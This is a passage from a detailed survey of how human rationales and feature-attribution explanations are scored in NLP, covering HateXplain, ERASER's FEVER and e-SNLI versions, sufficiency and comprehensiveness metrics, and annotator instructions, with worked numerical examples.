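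One of the Hindi posts translates roughly as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." The annotator highlighted the words for "feels offended," "dogs" and "bark." Three language models found "dogs" but missed the other two, which Rehman and colleagues say are very offensive in Hindi. A translated word list would probably miss them too.

*MFTCXplain* (2025) lists other datasets with highlights in Vietnamese, Persian, and English mixed with Tamil or Kannada. HateXplain remains the usual choice for English.

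### Scoring language models against the highlights

In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to label 500 HateXplain posts and list the words that led to each label. Only the 199 hateful and offensive posts had human highlights to compare with the models' lists. The label score below is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes.

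| Model | Label macro F1 | Highlight token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.8 | 69.6 |
| Mistral-Medium | 45.6 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 | 67.7 |
| BERT, trained on labels only (Mathew and colleagues) | 67.4 | 49.7 |

The language models matched the highlights much better than BERT did, but labelled the posts much less accurately. The comparison is rough, because Yang and colleagues used only hateful and offensive posts with three highlights, and their models could choose how many words to list. Still, the models could evidently identify the words people would highlight without correctly predicting the class people would choose. They mainly erred by rating posts as more serious than the annotators had, including many normal posts, which the highlight score excludes.

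Yang and colleagues then told the models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 65-year-old or a Muslim. Of 21 such personas, 11 significantly improved Mistral-Medium's labels. None significantly improved any model's highlights, and several made them worse.

The difference between labels and highlights is clearest for the political personas. Mistral-Medium called 53% of the posts hateful when answering as a left-wing person and 24% as a centrist. Across the left-wing, right-wing and centrist personas, alpha was 0.57 for the labels and 0.75 for the marked words. These values come from slightly different versions of alpha, but they suggest that the persona affected the model's labels more than the words it marked.

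One post in the sample jokes that white South Africans look corporate even in swimming costumes. The dataset labels it hateful, which seems hard to defend. GPT-OSS-120B also labeled it hateful when answering as someone with higher education, and its reasoning identified "white" and "south africans" as the key words. When answering as a right-wing person, the model labeled the post normal, but the prompt still required a list of words, so it selected "white".

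Rehman and colleagues found a similar split with somewhat older models. On the Hindi texts, Llama 3.1 matched the human highlights better than GPT-4o or Mistral, with a token F1 of 0.426, but only 51.7% of its labels were correct. About 66% of the Hindi texts are not hateful, so always answering "not hateful" would probably have been more accurate.

In both studies the models themselves chose which words to list, and Yang and colleagues note that such lists may not reflect what happened inside the model. *HateXScore* (2026) scores explanations without relying on overlap alone. Its checks include whether the quoted words affected the decision and whether the explanation identifies the group under attack. On HateXplain and a second collection of explicit hate, nearly all the models stated a clear decision, but only some gave reasons that passed these checks. Mistral 7B often quoted irrelevant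 parts of a post, although its labels were about as accurate as the other models'.

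## ERASER: FEVER and e-SNLI scored on one benchmark

The overlap scores that Mathew and colleagues reported for HateXplain came from ERASER, a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. ERASER puts seven datasets into one format, so the same program can score explanations for FEVER and e-SNLI. But DeYoung's team had to change both datasets to fit this format, and equal scores on the two don't mean equally good explanations.

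### What the conversion left out

DeYoung and colleagues deleted every "not enough info" claim from FEVER, along with every claim whose evidence came from more than one page. This filter would remove the claim about the Rodney King riots, which needs sentences from two pages. The remaining 110,190 claims are all either supported or refuted, and each comes with one Wikipedia text of about 12 sentences and 327 tokens. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, found that one evidence sentence is enough for 96,702 of the 97,957 remaining training claims, or 98.7%.

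A match therefore means less than it did in the original task. FEVER systems had to find the right Wikipedia page before picking a sentence, while a model in ERASER is given the page. With about 1.5 pieces of evidence per claim, a sentence picked at random from that page would be right roughly one time in eight. The model is also never given a page that fails to settle the claim, so even a perfect score can't show that it would detect missing evidence.

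*Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021), which uses this version of FEVER, argues that human evidence in fact-checking marks the information a model needs for its verdict, so finding it is more a step in the task than a sign of plausibility.

e-SNLI needed less work. DeYoung and colleagues kept the highlights, dropped the written explanations and stored the premise and the hypothesis as separate documents. Their overview lists 911,938 training items for e-SNLI, but this is the number of documents, and there are only 549,309 sentence pairs.

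Dropping the written explanations avoids the problem of scoring free text, but a match then shows agreement only on which words matter, not on how they are connected. For e-SNLI, ERASER's reference is the highlighted words, which Camburu and colleagues had meant as a preparatory step before writing explanations.

### Is FEVER's evidence exhaustive?

DeYoung and colleagues distinguish rationales that are enough to support a label from exhaustive ones, which mark all the supporting evidence. They list FEVER and e-SNLI as exhaustive, "more or less", by default. Carton and colleagues, who also used ERASER, agree that e-SNLI is exhaustive but say FEVER's evidence may not cover everything relevant. Glockner and colleagues also treat FEVER's evidence as incomplete.

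The answer affects how to read a score, because a model loses points for citing valid evidence that the annotator left out. For example, one FEVER claim says that Joan Crawford had four marriages. Her page contains the sentence "Crawford married four times", and the next sentence describes how her first three marriages ended and how the last one did. Either sentence is enough to support the claim. The dataset records both, but if the annotator had stopped after the first, a model that cited only the second would have scored zero.

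Carton and colleagues seem to be right, because Thorne and colleagues found a recall of only 72.36% when they compared FEVER's annotators with experts. The gap may be smaller in ERASER, since the experts searched all of Wikipedia, while the benchmark only requires the evidence on one short page to be complete.

DeYoung and colleagues measured such a gap for film reviews. The original annotators had marked 7.45% of the text in the validation reviews. When the researchers collected exhaustive rationales for 50 reviews, the share was 19.10%. They didn't do the same for FEVER or e-SNLI, so the benchmark has no similar check for either. The label "exhaustive" is also doubtful for e-SNLI, because annotators couldn't highlight the premise of neutral pairs.

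### Two kappas that measure different things

DeYoung and colleagues report human agreement on the rationales in most of the datasets and describe it as substantial or better in each.

| | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.854 | 0.743 |
| Token F1 | 0.871 | 0.799 |
| Items compared | 24 | 9,807 |
| Comparison | Research team against the existing evidence | Each of three annotators against the majority of the three |

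FEVER's higher kappa comes from only 24 documents. The reported spread is 0.196, and if that is the standard deviation across documents, the margin of error is about 0.08. Members of the team that built the benchmark made the comparison, so they may have understood the task better than a new annotator would. Using whole sentences as rationales also affects kappa, because two people who choose the same thirty-word sentence agree on all thirty words after a single decision and can't disagree about where the rationale starts or ends.

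For e-SNLI the sample is large, but the majority includes the vote of the annotator being compared with it. This inflates kappa more than one might expect. Suppose three people each mark a quarter of the words completely at random. The kappa between any two of them is 0. But each person agrees with the majority on 81.25% of the words, where the kappa formula expects 67.2% by chance, so kappa with the majority is

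(0.8125 − 0.672)/(1 − 0.672) = 0.43.

The reported 0.743 is well above that, so e-SNLI's annotators do agree. To see how much, suppose all three make the same choice on half the words and choose at random on the other half, again marking a quarter of the words overall. Kappa with the majority is then 0.73, close to the reported figure, while kappa between two people is only 0.50. Real annotators don't behave this simply, but agreement between two of them could easily be nearer to 0.5 than to 0.74, similar to the alpha of 0.49 that Muscato and colleagues give for HateXplain's highlights.

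The table therefore doesn't establish that people agree more about FEVER's evidence than about e-SNLI's highlights. A fairer comparison would use pairs of independent annotators on both datasets and enough FEVER claims to narrow the margin of error.

### Removing the rationale, or keeping nothing else

ERASER also tries to measure faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives to its predicted label for the full text x, and let r be the words in its rationale. Then

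comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

A faithful rationale should have a high comprehensiveness score, because removing it should hurt the prediction. It should have a low sufficiency score, because the rationale alone should preserve the prediction. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means that the rationale is sufficient, and some later papers reverse the sign. Comprehensiveness is unrelated to whether a human rationale is exhaustive.

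The faulty classifier in the film review example at the start relies only on the word "throughout". It might give "positive" a probability of 0.90 when that word is present and 0.50 when it is absent.

| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leads are funny and warm | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| throughout | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0 |

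The phrase that matches the human highlight perfectly does badly on both measures, and "throughout" does well on both.

Attribution methods score every word, so someone has to decide how many words make up the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results instead of choosing a single number. Suppose a 100-word review starts at a probability of 0.90, and removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 words lowers it to 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30. The drops are 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60, and their mean is 0.34. The printed formula gives 0.28 because it divides by six instead of five, presumably to include a first step with no words removed.

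The percentages don't fully achieve their purpose of making texts of different lengths comparable. On a FEVER page of 327 tokens, the five steps remove about 3, 16, 33, 65 and 164 tokens. On an e-SNLI pair of 21 words, the top 1% is a fifth of a word and the top 5% is one word. Removing half the text deletes about six sentences' worth from a FEVER page, but may take out most of the words that carry the meaning of an e-SNLI pair.

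### How the attribution methods scored

For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues trained one BERT-based classifier and explained its predictions with attention weights, gradients and LIME. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's representation. The researchers also gave the words random scores as a baseline.

| Dataset and method | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
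|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| FEVER, gradients | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| FEVER, LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| FEVER, random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI, attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI, gradients | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| e-SNLI, LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI, random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On FEVER, attention and gradients agree with the human evidence slightly less than random scores do, but only by about 0.01, so both probably perform at about chance level. The classifier itself predicted the labels well, with an F1 of 0.870. Attention also does no better than random scores on sufficiency and hardly better on comprehensiveness, so its low agreement with the human evidence may reflect a poor explanation and not just a strict reference.

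On e-SNLI, attention agrees with human rationales more than random scores do, but its sufficiency is worse (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). This means that the words attention ranks highest preserve the model's prediction less well than words picked at random. A researcher who looked only at AUPRC, which measures agreement with the human rationales, would have preferred attention to the random baseline.

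DeYoung and colleagues observe that attention tends to match human rationales better than the other methods but is less faithful. The AUPRC scores, which measure the match with human rationales, support the first part of this on the other five datasets, but on FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME has the best result on all three measures. LIME has an advantage on the two faithfulness measures, though, because it scores words by deleting some of them and seeing how the output changes, much as the measures do.

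### Thirty words or two

The average piece of evidence in ERASER's training data is 31.3 tokens long for FEVER and 1.8 for e-SNLI. e-SNLI pairs usually have more than one highlighted span, and Carton and colleagues count a total of 5.0 highlighted words per pair. For FEVER they count 53.6, including the claim.

This difference affects AUPRC even after allowing for chance. For example, a 300-word page might have one 30-word evidence sentence, and a 20-word sentence pair might have five highlighted words. Suppose that, for each text, an attribution method ranks three of the human-marked words first and orders the rest at random.

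| Ranking | Page with a 30-word evidence sentence | Pair with five highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| All words in random order | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Three marked words first, the rest random | 0.23 | 0.78 |

These are expected average precisions. The method does the same thing in both cases. On the FEVER page, three words may be all the classifier needs. For the Crawford claim, "married four times" would be enough. But the FEVER reference includes every word of the sentence, so the method loses points for not ranking words such as "the" and "of" above the rest of the page. Even after subtracting the chance level, the gain is 0.11 on the FEVER page and 0.43 on the e-SNLI pair.

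LIME's AUPRC scores of 0.291 on FEVER and 0.513 on e-SNLI therefore don't show on which dataset its explanations are closer to human reasoning. Comparing LIME with attention on a single dataset is safer, since both are scored against the same human rationales, although whole-sentence rationales still favour a method that spreads its scores over neighbouring words.

By contrast, a model that selects whole sentences has an advantage on FEVER, because one correct choice captures every word of the evidence. ERASER's sentence-selecting model, which was trained on the human evidence, reached a token F1 of 0.812 there.

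Length also affects IOU F1, because a match requires an IOU above 0.5. If a person highlighted two words and a model finds only one of them, the IOU is 0.5 and the span counts as a miss. If the human span is a 31-word sentence, a model can mark any 16 consecutive words of it and get full credit, even if the decisive words are in the other half.

Sentence length distorts scores within FEVER too. The first Crawford sentence has 4 words and the second has 17. If both are in the reference, a model that marks only the first has a recall of 4/21 and a token F1 of 0.32. A model that marks only the second has a token F1 of 0.89, although either sentence is enough to support the claim. To avoid this, Glockner and colleagues count whole sentences and compare the model's choice with the most similar recorded rationale. Either Crawford sentence alone would then score 1.0. This is the better measure for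 a dataset whose annotators selected sentences.

### Faithfulness scores have weaknesses of their own

*Normalized AOPC* (2024) pairs two small models with explanations that are correct by construction. The model that relies on fewer input features still gets better comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, because deleting a few words removes everything it uses. The averaged scores are therefore suitable for comparing methods on one model, as in the table above, but risky for comparing different models.

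*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can inflate the scores without improving the explanations. When a benchmark removes words from a text, the result no longer looks like ordinary writing, so Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to tell complete texts from rationales alone and from texts with the rationale removed. Their program passed complete texts to the original classifier. It reported full confidence in the predicted label when the text contained only the rationale, and no confidence when the rationale was missing.

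On FEVER, this raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.09 to 0.91 and that of randomly chosen words from 0.04 to 0.91, while the classifier's label F1 fell only from 90.7 to 90.0. The explanations for complete texts stayed essentially the same, so their agreement with human evidence would hardly have changed.

An ordinary classifier has no such detector, and nothing suggests that ERASER's own results involved one. But classifiers can behave unpredictably on fragments unlike anything in their training data, so a drop in confidence may come from the odd input rather than the loss of the evidence.

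DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question. They said that the scores depend on the underlying model, so they reported random baselines. They released the test sets publicly, partly because they considered the choice of measures unsettled. They preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard" because they didn't want any single measure to determine which model was best.

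### The same measures on HateXplain

Mathew and colleagues adopted ERASER's agreement and faithfulness measures for HateXplain. They kept their fixed cut-off of five tokens for both, however many words people had highlighted, instead of averaging over several percentages of tokens.

Attention on BERT has a comprehensiveness of 0.447 on HateXplain and 0.105 on e-SNLI. The HateXplain score comes from removing about a fifth of an average post at once, while the e-SNLI score averages over several steps, some of which removed one word or less. The classifiers also differ, so the gap does not show that attention is four times as faithful for hateful posts.

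*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) warns that scores can't be compared across datasets when each dataset has its own cut-off. Selecting a fixed number of words also ignores differences between texts. According to *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), too low a number leaves out important words, and too high a number makes attribution methods appear to agree more than they do. In the extreme case, two methods that each select the whole text agree perfectly.

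*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), a study of six methods on e-SNLI, instead lets the number of words counted as important vary from text to text. The later refinement counts a word as important if its score stands out from its neighbours' scores and is above the average for the text. This suits short highlights better than a fixed five, but it would not help with FEVER, where the reference includes the whole evidence sentence, even its unimportant words.

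ERASER's measures are still in use. Sun describes agreement with human highlights as a common stand-in for plausibility, citing the benchmark. Muscato and colleagues applied versions of the measures to HateXplain and calculated the correlations between them. IOU F1 and token F1 had a correlation of 0.78, so explanations that scored high on one mostly scored high on the other. AUPRC had a correlation of −0.28 with a version of comprehensiveness that uses the word scores directly, and 0.57 with the matching version of sufficiency. If lower sufficiency is better in this version, as it is in ERASER, the explanations that ranked words most like people did tended to be less faithful.

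## Testing human rationales on trained models

If the explanations that most resemble people's highlights tend to be less faithful, the highlights themselves might score poorly on the faithfulness measures. Carton and colleagues tested this in 2020 by treating existing human rationales as if they were a model's explanations, then measuring how predictions changed when the model was given only the rationale or only the rest of the text.

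They used six datasets. In FEVER, e-SNLI and MultiRC (questions about short passages), a model has to compare two texts. In the other three, it labels a single text, which is a full film review, a one-sentence review snippet from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), or a Wikipedia comment that may contain a personal attack. On each dataset they trained RoBERTa and three older kinds of model: logistic regression (which adds up word weights), a random forest (which combines many decision trees), and an LSTM (a neural network that reads a text in order).

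They adjusted ERASER's two measures so that both run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. Sufficiency becomes 1 minus the drop in the model's confidence when it is given only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is still the drop in confidence when the rationale is removed. For both measures, a rise in confidence counts as a drop of zero.

On five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests. Their comprehensiveness was about 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa and far lower for the two simpler models. The annotators' instructions did not predict these scores well. For RoBERTa, e-SNLI had the highest comprehensiveness, which would be expected if its highlights are exhaustive, but second were the film reviews, whose annotators were not asked to mark everything.

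### Two items with almost the same score

One FEVER claim is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The Wikipedia page introduces *No Way Out* as Puff Daddy's debut album, and the next sentence begins "It was released on July 1, 1997". The human rationale leaves out the album's title, and its sufficiency is 0.005. Carton and colleagues class this as a human failure because the annotator left out information the model needed.

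The annotator may not be at fault, since FEVER's rules allowed annotators to use the page title to work out what "It" meant. The model's prediction is also strange. This version of FEVER has only two labels, so a drop of 0.995 means that nearly all the probability moved from one label to the other. A person who saw only the claim and the second sentence might wonder what "It" was, but would have no reason to reach the opposite verdict.

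In one e-SNLI item, the premise describes a man who sits on a couch and the hypothesis says he is "laying down" on it. The worker marked "sits" and "laying" as the rationale, which has a sufficiency score of 0.002. Carton and colleagues classify this as a failure of the metric. In their view, the two words are enough to show a contradiction, and the score is low only because the model hasn't learned that sitting rules out lying down.

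That diagnosis is also open to doubt, because the same rationale has a comprehensiveness of 0.999. The model's prediction collapses without "sits" and "laying", so it clearly depended on them. The model may have learned the rule for complete sentences but been unable to apply it to two isolated words. Those words also don't show that both sentences are about the same man, which a contradiction requires and a person who knows the task would assume.

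The scores of 0.005 and 0.002 are practically the same. Carton and colleagues could tell the two cases apart only by reading the items and judging whether the marked words ought to be enough.

Sometimes the human rationale is incomplete and the model's prediction is also wrong. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) gives the example of a false FEVER claim that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The human rationale leaves out a sentence saying that the company has belonged to the Wanda Group since 2016. The paper's best model included that sentence in its rationale but still labelled the claim "supported".

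### Correcting for what a model predicts from nothing

One Wikipedia comment is just "makes sense. have a good one". It contains no attack, so the human rationale is empty. This empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0, because the model predicts "no attack" even when given no text.

To correct for such defaults, Carton and colleagues measured how much the full text adds to the model's confidence in its predicted label. They call this the null difference:

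N = max(0, m(x) − m(empty input)).

An empty rationale has a sufficiency of 1 − N, and a rationale that covers the whole text has a comprehensiveness of N. They used these values to rescale the scores S and C of the actual rationale:

normalized sufficiency = (S − (1 − N)) / N

normalized comprehensiveness = C / N.

They set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

Before the correction, removing FEVER's evidence affected RoBERTa more when the claim was refuted than when it was supported. This difference could come from the model's default predictions rather than from refuting evidence being more distinctive. Suppose the model gives "supported" a probability of 0.70 and "refuted" 0.30 on an empty input. If removing the evidence returned the model to those probabilities, a fully confident prediction would drop by 0.30 for a supported claim and by 0.70 for a refuted one.

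| | Refuted claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the full text | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability from an empty input | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Probability with the rationale removed | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Null difference | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Normalized comprehensiveness | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In both invented cases, removing the rationale takes the model 60% of the way back to its default. The raw scores differ only because the model already leaned towards "supported". When Carton and colleagues applied the correction to the real data, the difference between FEVER's classes largely disappeared, so they attributed it to the model's bias. Similar differences remained in MultiRC and the film reviews.

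The album item shows how strong such a default can be. Carton and colleagues counted the claim as part of every FEVER rationale, so removing the rationale removed the claim too. The item's comprehensiveness was only 0.224, so the model still gave its original label a probability of about 0.77 without a claim to check.

Normalization also changes the main result by removing the general tendency for weaker models to score higher. Logistic regression was often unsure of its predictions, with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7 on SST. If a useless rationale lowers its probability from 0.60 to 0.50, sufficiency is still 0.90, but if RoBERTa's falls from 0.99 to 0.50, sufficiency is 0.51. Much of RoBERTa's apparent disadvantage therefore came from its confidence rather than a worse match with human reasoning.

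Dividing by N exaggerates small differences when N is small, though. If the full text raises the probability only from 0.50 to 0.55, a drop of 0.05 is enough for perfect comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues found very high normalized scores for logistic regression on SST for this reason. They also found that scores could keep changing during training after accuracy had levelled off, as sufficiency did on FEVER, so the same rationales can score differently on two versions of a model with the same accuracy.

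*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) used both normalized measures to score explanations from attribution methods. *Normalized AOPC* went further by searching for the best and worst scores that any ordering of the words could get from a given model. The upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same texts, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Rescaling to these limits often changed which model looked most faithful but rarely changed the ranking of attribution methods within a model.

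### Accuracy on rationales alone

Sufficiency measures a model's confidence in its predicted label, right or wrong. If a model wrongly labels a claim "supported" from both the full text and the rationale, the rationale gets a high sufficiency score, even if the annotator marked it as proof that the claim is false. Carton and colleagues therefore also measured how often RoBERTa chose the correct label.

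A rationale can lower a model's confidence and still help it choose correctly. On MultiRC, human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85, and RoBERTa was more accurate with them than with the full text. On SST, their sufficiency was almost identical, but RoBERTa was less accurate with them than with the full text. In the 2021 follow-up, BERT had a similar accuracy gain on MultiRC.

| Dataset | BERT's accuracy on the full text | On the human rationale alone |
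|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% |
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% |

FEVER's evidence looks almost perfectly sufficient here, but the rationale again includes the claim. In the experiments on FEVER's wording, RoBERTa labeled about 79% of supported and refuted claims correctly from the claim alone, so the evidence accounts for perhaps ten of the 89 points.

On MultiRC, too, replacing the full text with the human rationale rarely turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. BERT chose the wrong label for 26% of the items when it saw only the rationale, and it got 27% of those right with the full text. The rationale therefore made a correct answer wrong in about 7% of all items. In another 19%, BERT was wrong either way.

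Carton and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on rationales alone, so that it could adapt to them. Accuracy improved on four of the six datasets, and the gain was significant on e-SNLI. They saw this as a hopeful sign that human rationales contain information that models could learn to use.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan trained BERT on both full texts and rationales, and its accuracy on e-SNLI's rationales rose to nearly 100%. They attribute this to label leakage, because workers followed different highlighting rules for each label. Under those rules, a pair with no highlighted words in the premise must be neutral, and one with none in the hypothesis must be an entailment, so a model can learn to identify both labels without understanding any of the words.

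The follow-up suggests that tests on an ordinary model underestimate human rationales, because the model was not trained on texts with most of the words missing, and that tests on a model trained on rationales overestimate them. The true value would lie between the two. For FEVER the two figures are close, which makes the result fairly secure. For e-SNLI they range from 73.9% to nearly 100%, which is consistent with almost any judgment of the highlights.

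### Removing rationale words at random

A rationale that covers the entire text would be perfectly sufficient but useless as an explanation. To detect unnecessary words in rationales, Carton and colleagues removed a growing share of each rationale's words at random, in steps of 5%, and recalculated both normalized scores. They call the results fidelity curves. Each removed word went back into the rest of the text, which affects comprehensiveness.

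Suppose a classifier needs only one positive word to call a film review positive, and the rationale is "funny" and "warm". If "funny" is removed from the rationale, the rationale is still sufficient because "warm" is enough. But it is no longer comprehensive, because "funny" is now in the rest of the text and is enough there too. The opposite happens in the couch example if the model needs both verbs to predict a contradiction. Without "laying", the rationale is no longer sufficient, but it is still comprehensive because the rest of the text lacks "sits".

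| What the rationale contains | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Few words, each informative by itself | falls fast | falls fast |
| Several words that do the same job | falls slowly | falls fast |
| Many irrelevant words | falls slowly | falls slowly |
| Words that work only together | falls fast | falls slowly |

The film reviews, SST and the Wikipedia comments followed the second pattern, which makes sense because one review can contain many signs of approval. e-SNLI and MultiRC mostly followed the last one. This fits e-SNLI's task, where the label depends on how the words in its two sentences relate to each other.

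FEVER's scores fell fast on both measures. Carton and colleagues interpret this as a sign of irrelevant words, but under their own scheme, this pattern should indicate a short rationale in which each word is informative. Neither reading fits very well, because FEVER's rationales are whole sentences, which do contain filler, and filler should slow the fall. If the random deletions also removed parts of the claim, that could explain both fast falls.

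Carton, Kanoria and Tan compared the effects of removing words from human rationales and adding irrelevant ones. On MultiRC, the rationales lost their advantage over the full text once about 40% of their words were gone, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER and e-SNLI, a rationale apparently had to keep more than 90% of its words to be useful. Two explanations can get almost the same token F1 even though one is much less useful to the model. For a five-word rationale, one missing word gives 0.89 and one extra word gives 0.91.

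### Fragments unlike the training data

In all the tests on ordinary models, as already noted for ERASER, confidence may drop just because the input is an odd fragment such as "sits laying". The results also depend on how words are hidden. When Carton, Kanoria and Tan replaced the unmarked words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them, BERT's accuracy was lower on all three of their datasets, even with the same rationales. The difference almost vanished after BERT had also been trained on rationales.

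Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, partly reject this objection. They argue that for one fixed model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the drop, and that a model trained on fragments would be a different model. Their concern is that training gives a model no information about how to treat fragments, so its predictions on them depend partly on accidents such as its random starting weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

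This argument also applies to the correction for empty inputs. Ordinary training doesn't include empty texts, so the null difference may depend partly on the same accidents.

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add a shortened copy of every training text, keeping a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. The faithfulness scores changed much more. On FEVER, where they never removed the claim, the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations fell from 33.9 to 22.1 points. On SNLI, the best search method found small sets of words that preserved all of an ordinary model's confidence, but the best sets it found for a retrained model lowered its confidence by 14.2 points.

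Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, hide anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch. They then use a statistical test to check whether texts with hidden words still fall outside the model's training distribution. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also fine-tunes the model to reduce this problem.

Unlike human rationales, random deletions are unrelated to the label, so training on them can't leak it. Scoring e-SNLI's highlights on a model trained this way would help narrow the gap between 73.9% and nearly 100%. It would also help show whether a low score comes from the test, the rationale or the model. If the same highlight scores well on the retrained model, the original test probably caused the low score. If it scores well only after a missing sentence is added, the rationale was incomplete. In the Legendary Entertainment example,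 the added sentence made no difference, which suggests the problem was in the model.

### The same rationales in newer models

HateXplain was not among the six datasets, but *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) included it with e-SNLI and four others. The study tested BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, each with between 110 and 160 million parameters. On e-SNLI, BERT's score was far from those of the other three. ModernBERT was generally more confident of the correct label when it saw only the rationale than when it saw the full text. The same highlights can therefore look insufficient for one model and better than the full text for another of similar size.

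A test on HateXplain compared the words highlighted by any annotator with only those highlighted by every annotator. The larger set was more sufficient for all four models. This was likely regardless of how good the extra words were, because the larger set includes every word in the smaller one.

Kamp and colleagues also found that models were often more accurate on texts where the rationale seemed insufficient. They conclude that sufficiency mostly reflects the influence of the unmarked words and is a weak measure of how informative the rationale is. Some of the higher accuracy follows from arithmetic, because they measured the probability of the correct label, which can't fall by 0.8 unless it was at least 0.8 with the full text. The model must therefore have labelled every text with a drop that large correctly.

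### When the criteria disagree

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different rationales even when the test is perfectly reliable. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this using an invented model with four input features. The model's probability for the predicted label can be set to 1.00 when all four features are present.

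| Rationale | Probability from the rationale alone | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Both measurements are correct, but they give different results. Features 2 and 3 do better on sufficiency because they preserve more of the prediction, while features 3 and 4 do better on comprehensiveness because removing them weakens the prediction more.

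Shanklin and colleagues argue that a rationale is ambiguous, because it could mean either that its features are enough for the model's prediction or that the prediction depends on them. Researchers have to choose one meaning and justify it by the purpose of the explanation. In the paper's main example, US rules on explaining credit refusals support comparing a rejected applicant with someone who only just qualified, but they don't determine how to rank two factors that hurt the applicant only in combination.

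The people who marked human rationales were explaining a label and made no claim about any model. FEVER's annotators had to select enough evidence to settle a claim, so a sufficiency test, which checks whether a model can reach the verdict from that evidence, is at least close to their task. A low comprehensiveness score doesn't mean they chose badly, because the page may contain another sentence that proves the same thing. A low sufficiency score is a reason to read the item, but it counts against the annotator only if a person would also find the marked text inadequate.

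## How instructions and annotator disagreement change the reference

Whether a person finds the marked text adequate also depends on the person and on the researchers' instructions. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, varied both. They picked 100 film-review sentences from SST-2 and 100 multiple-choice common-sense questions from CoS-E, keeping only items with a correct and fairly obvious answer. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each item with its answer and marked the words that mattered to the answer. Three workers annotated each item under each set of instructions.

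### Careless workers

Chiang and Lee first kept the instructions fixed and recruited Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates (the share of a worker's past tasks that customers accepted) above 80%, 90% or 95%. The instructions told everyone to mark at least one word, but on the commonsense questions, about 17% of the annotations from the 80% group were empty. In the 95% group, about 1.7% of the workers submitted empty annotations. One figure counts annotations and the other counts workers, so the gap isn't exactly tenfold, but the 95% group clearly read the instructions more carefully.

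Rejecting empty annotations doesn't catch everyone who is guessing. In all three groups, some workers marked only the first word of a text, or random words, mostly ones like "the" and "is". Workers with the platform's "Master" qualification were not reliably better. For the rest of the study, Chiang and Lee chose workers by hand after ten trial tasks.

According to one review, the papers that introduced e-SNLI and FEVER describe the instructions in detail but not the workers' qualifications. Linking highlights to written explanations gave e-SNLI some protection against random highlighting. HateXplain's pilot tested how well workers classified posts but not how well they highlighted reasons.

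### Seven ways to ask for the important words

Chiang and Lee then gave the selected workers seven versions of the instructions. Two versions used the same wording but added different example annotations. The table shows the average share of words that people marked.

| Instruction | Film sentences | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mark words that support the answer | 36% | 32% |
| Mark words critical for predicting it | 29% | 43% |
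| Extract parts that support it | 32% | 30% |
| Extract parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 36% |
| Parts that support it, with examples marking few words | 36% | 33% |
| Parts that support it, with examples marking long phrases | 45% | 38% |
| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 20% |

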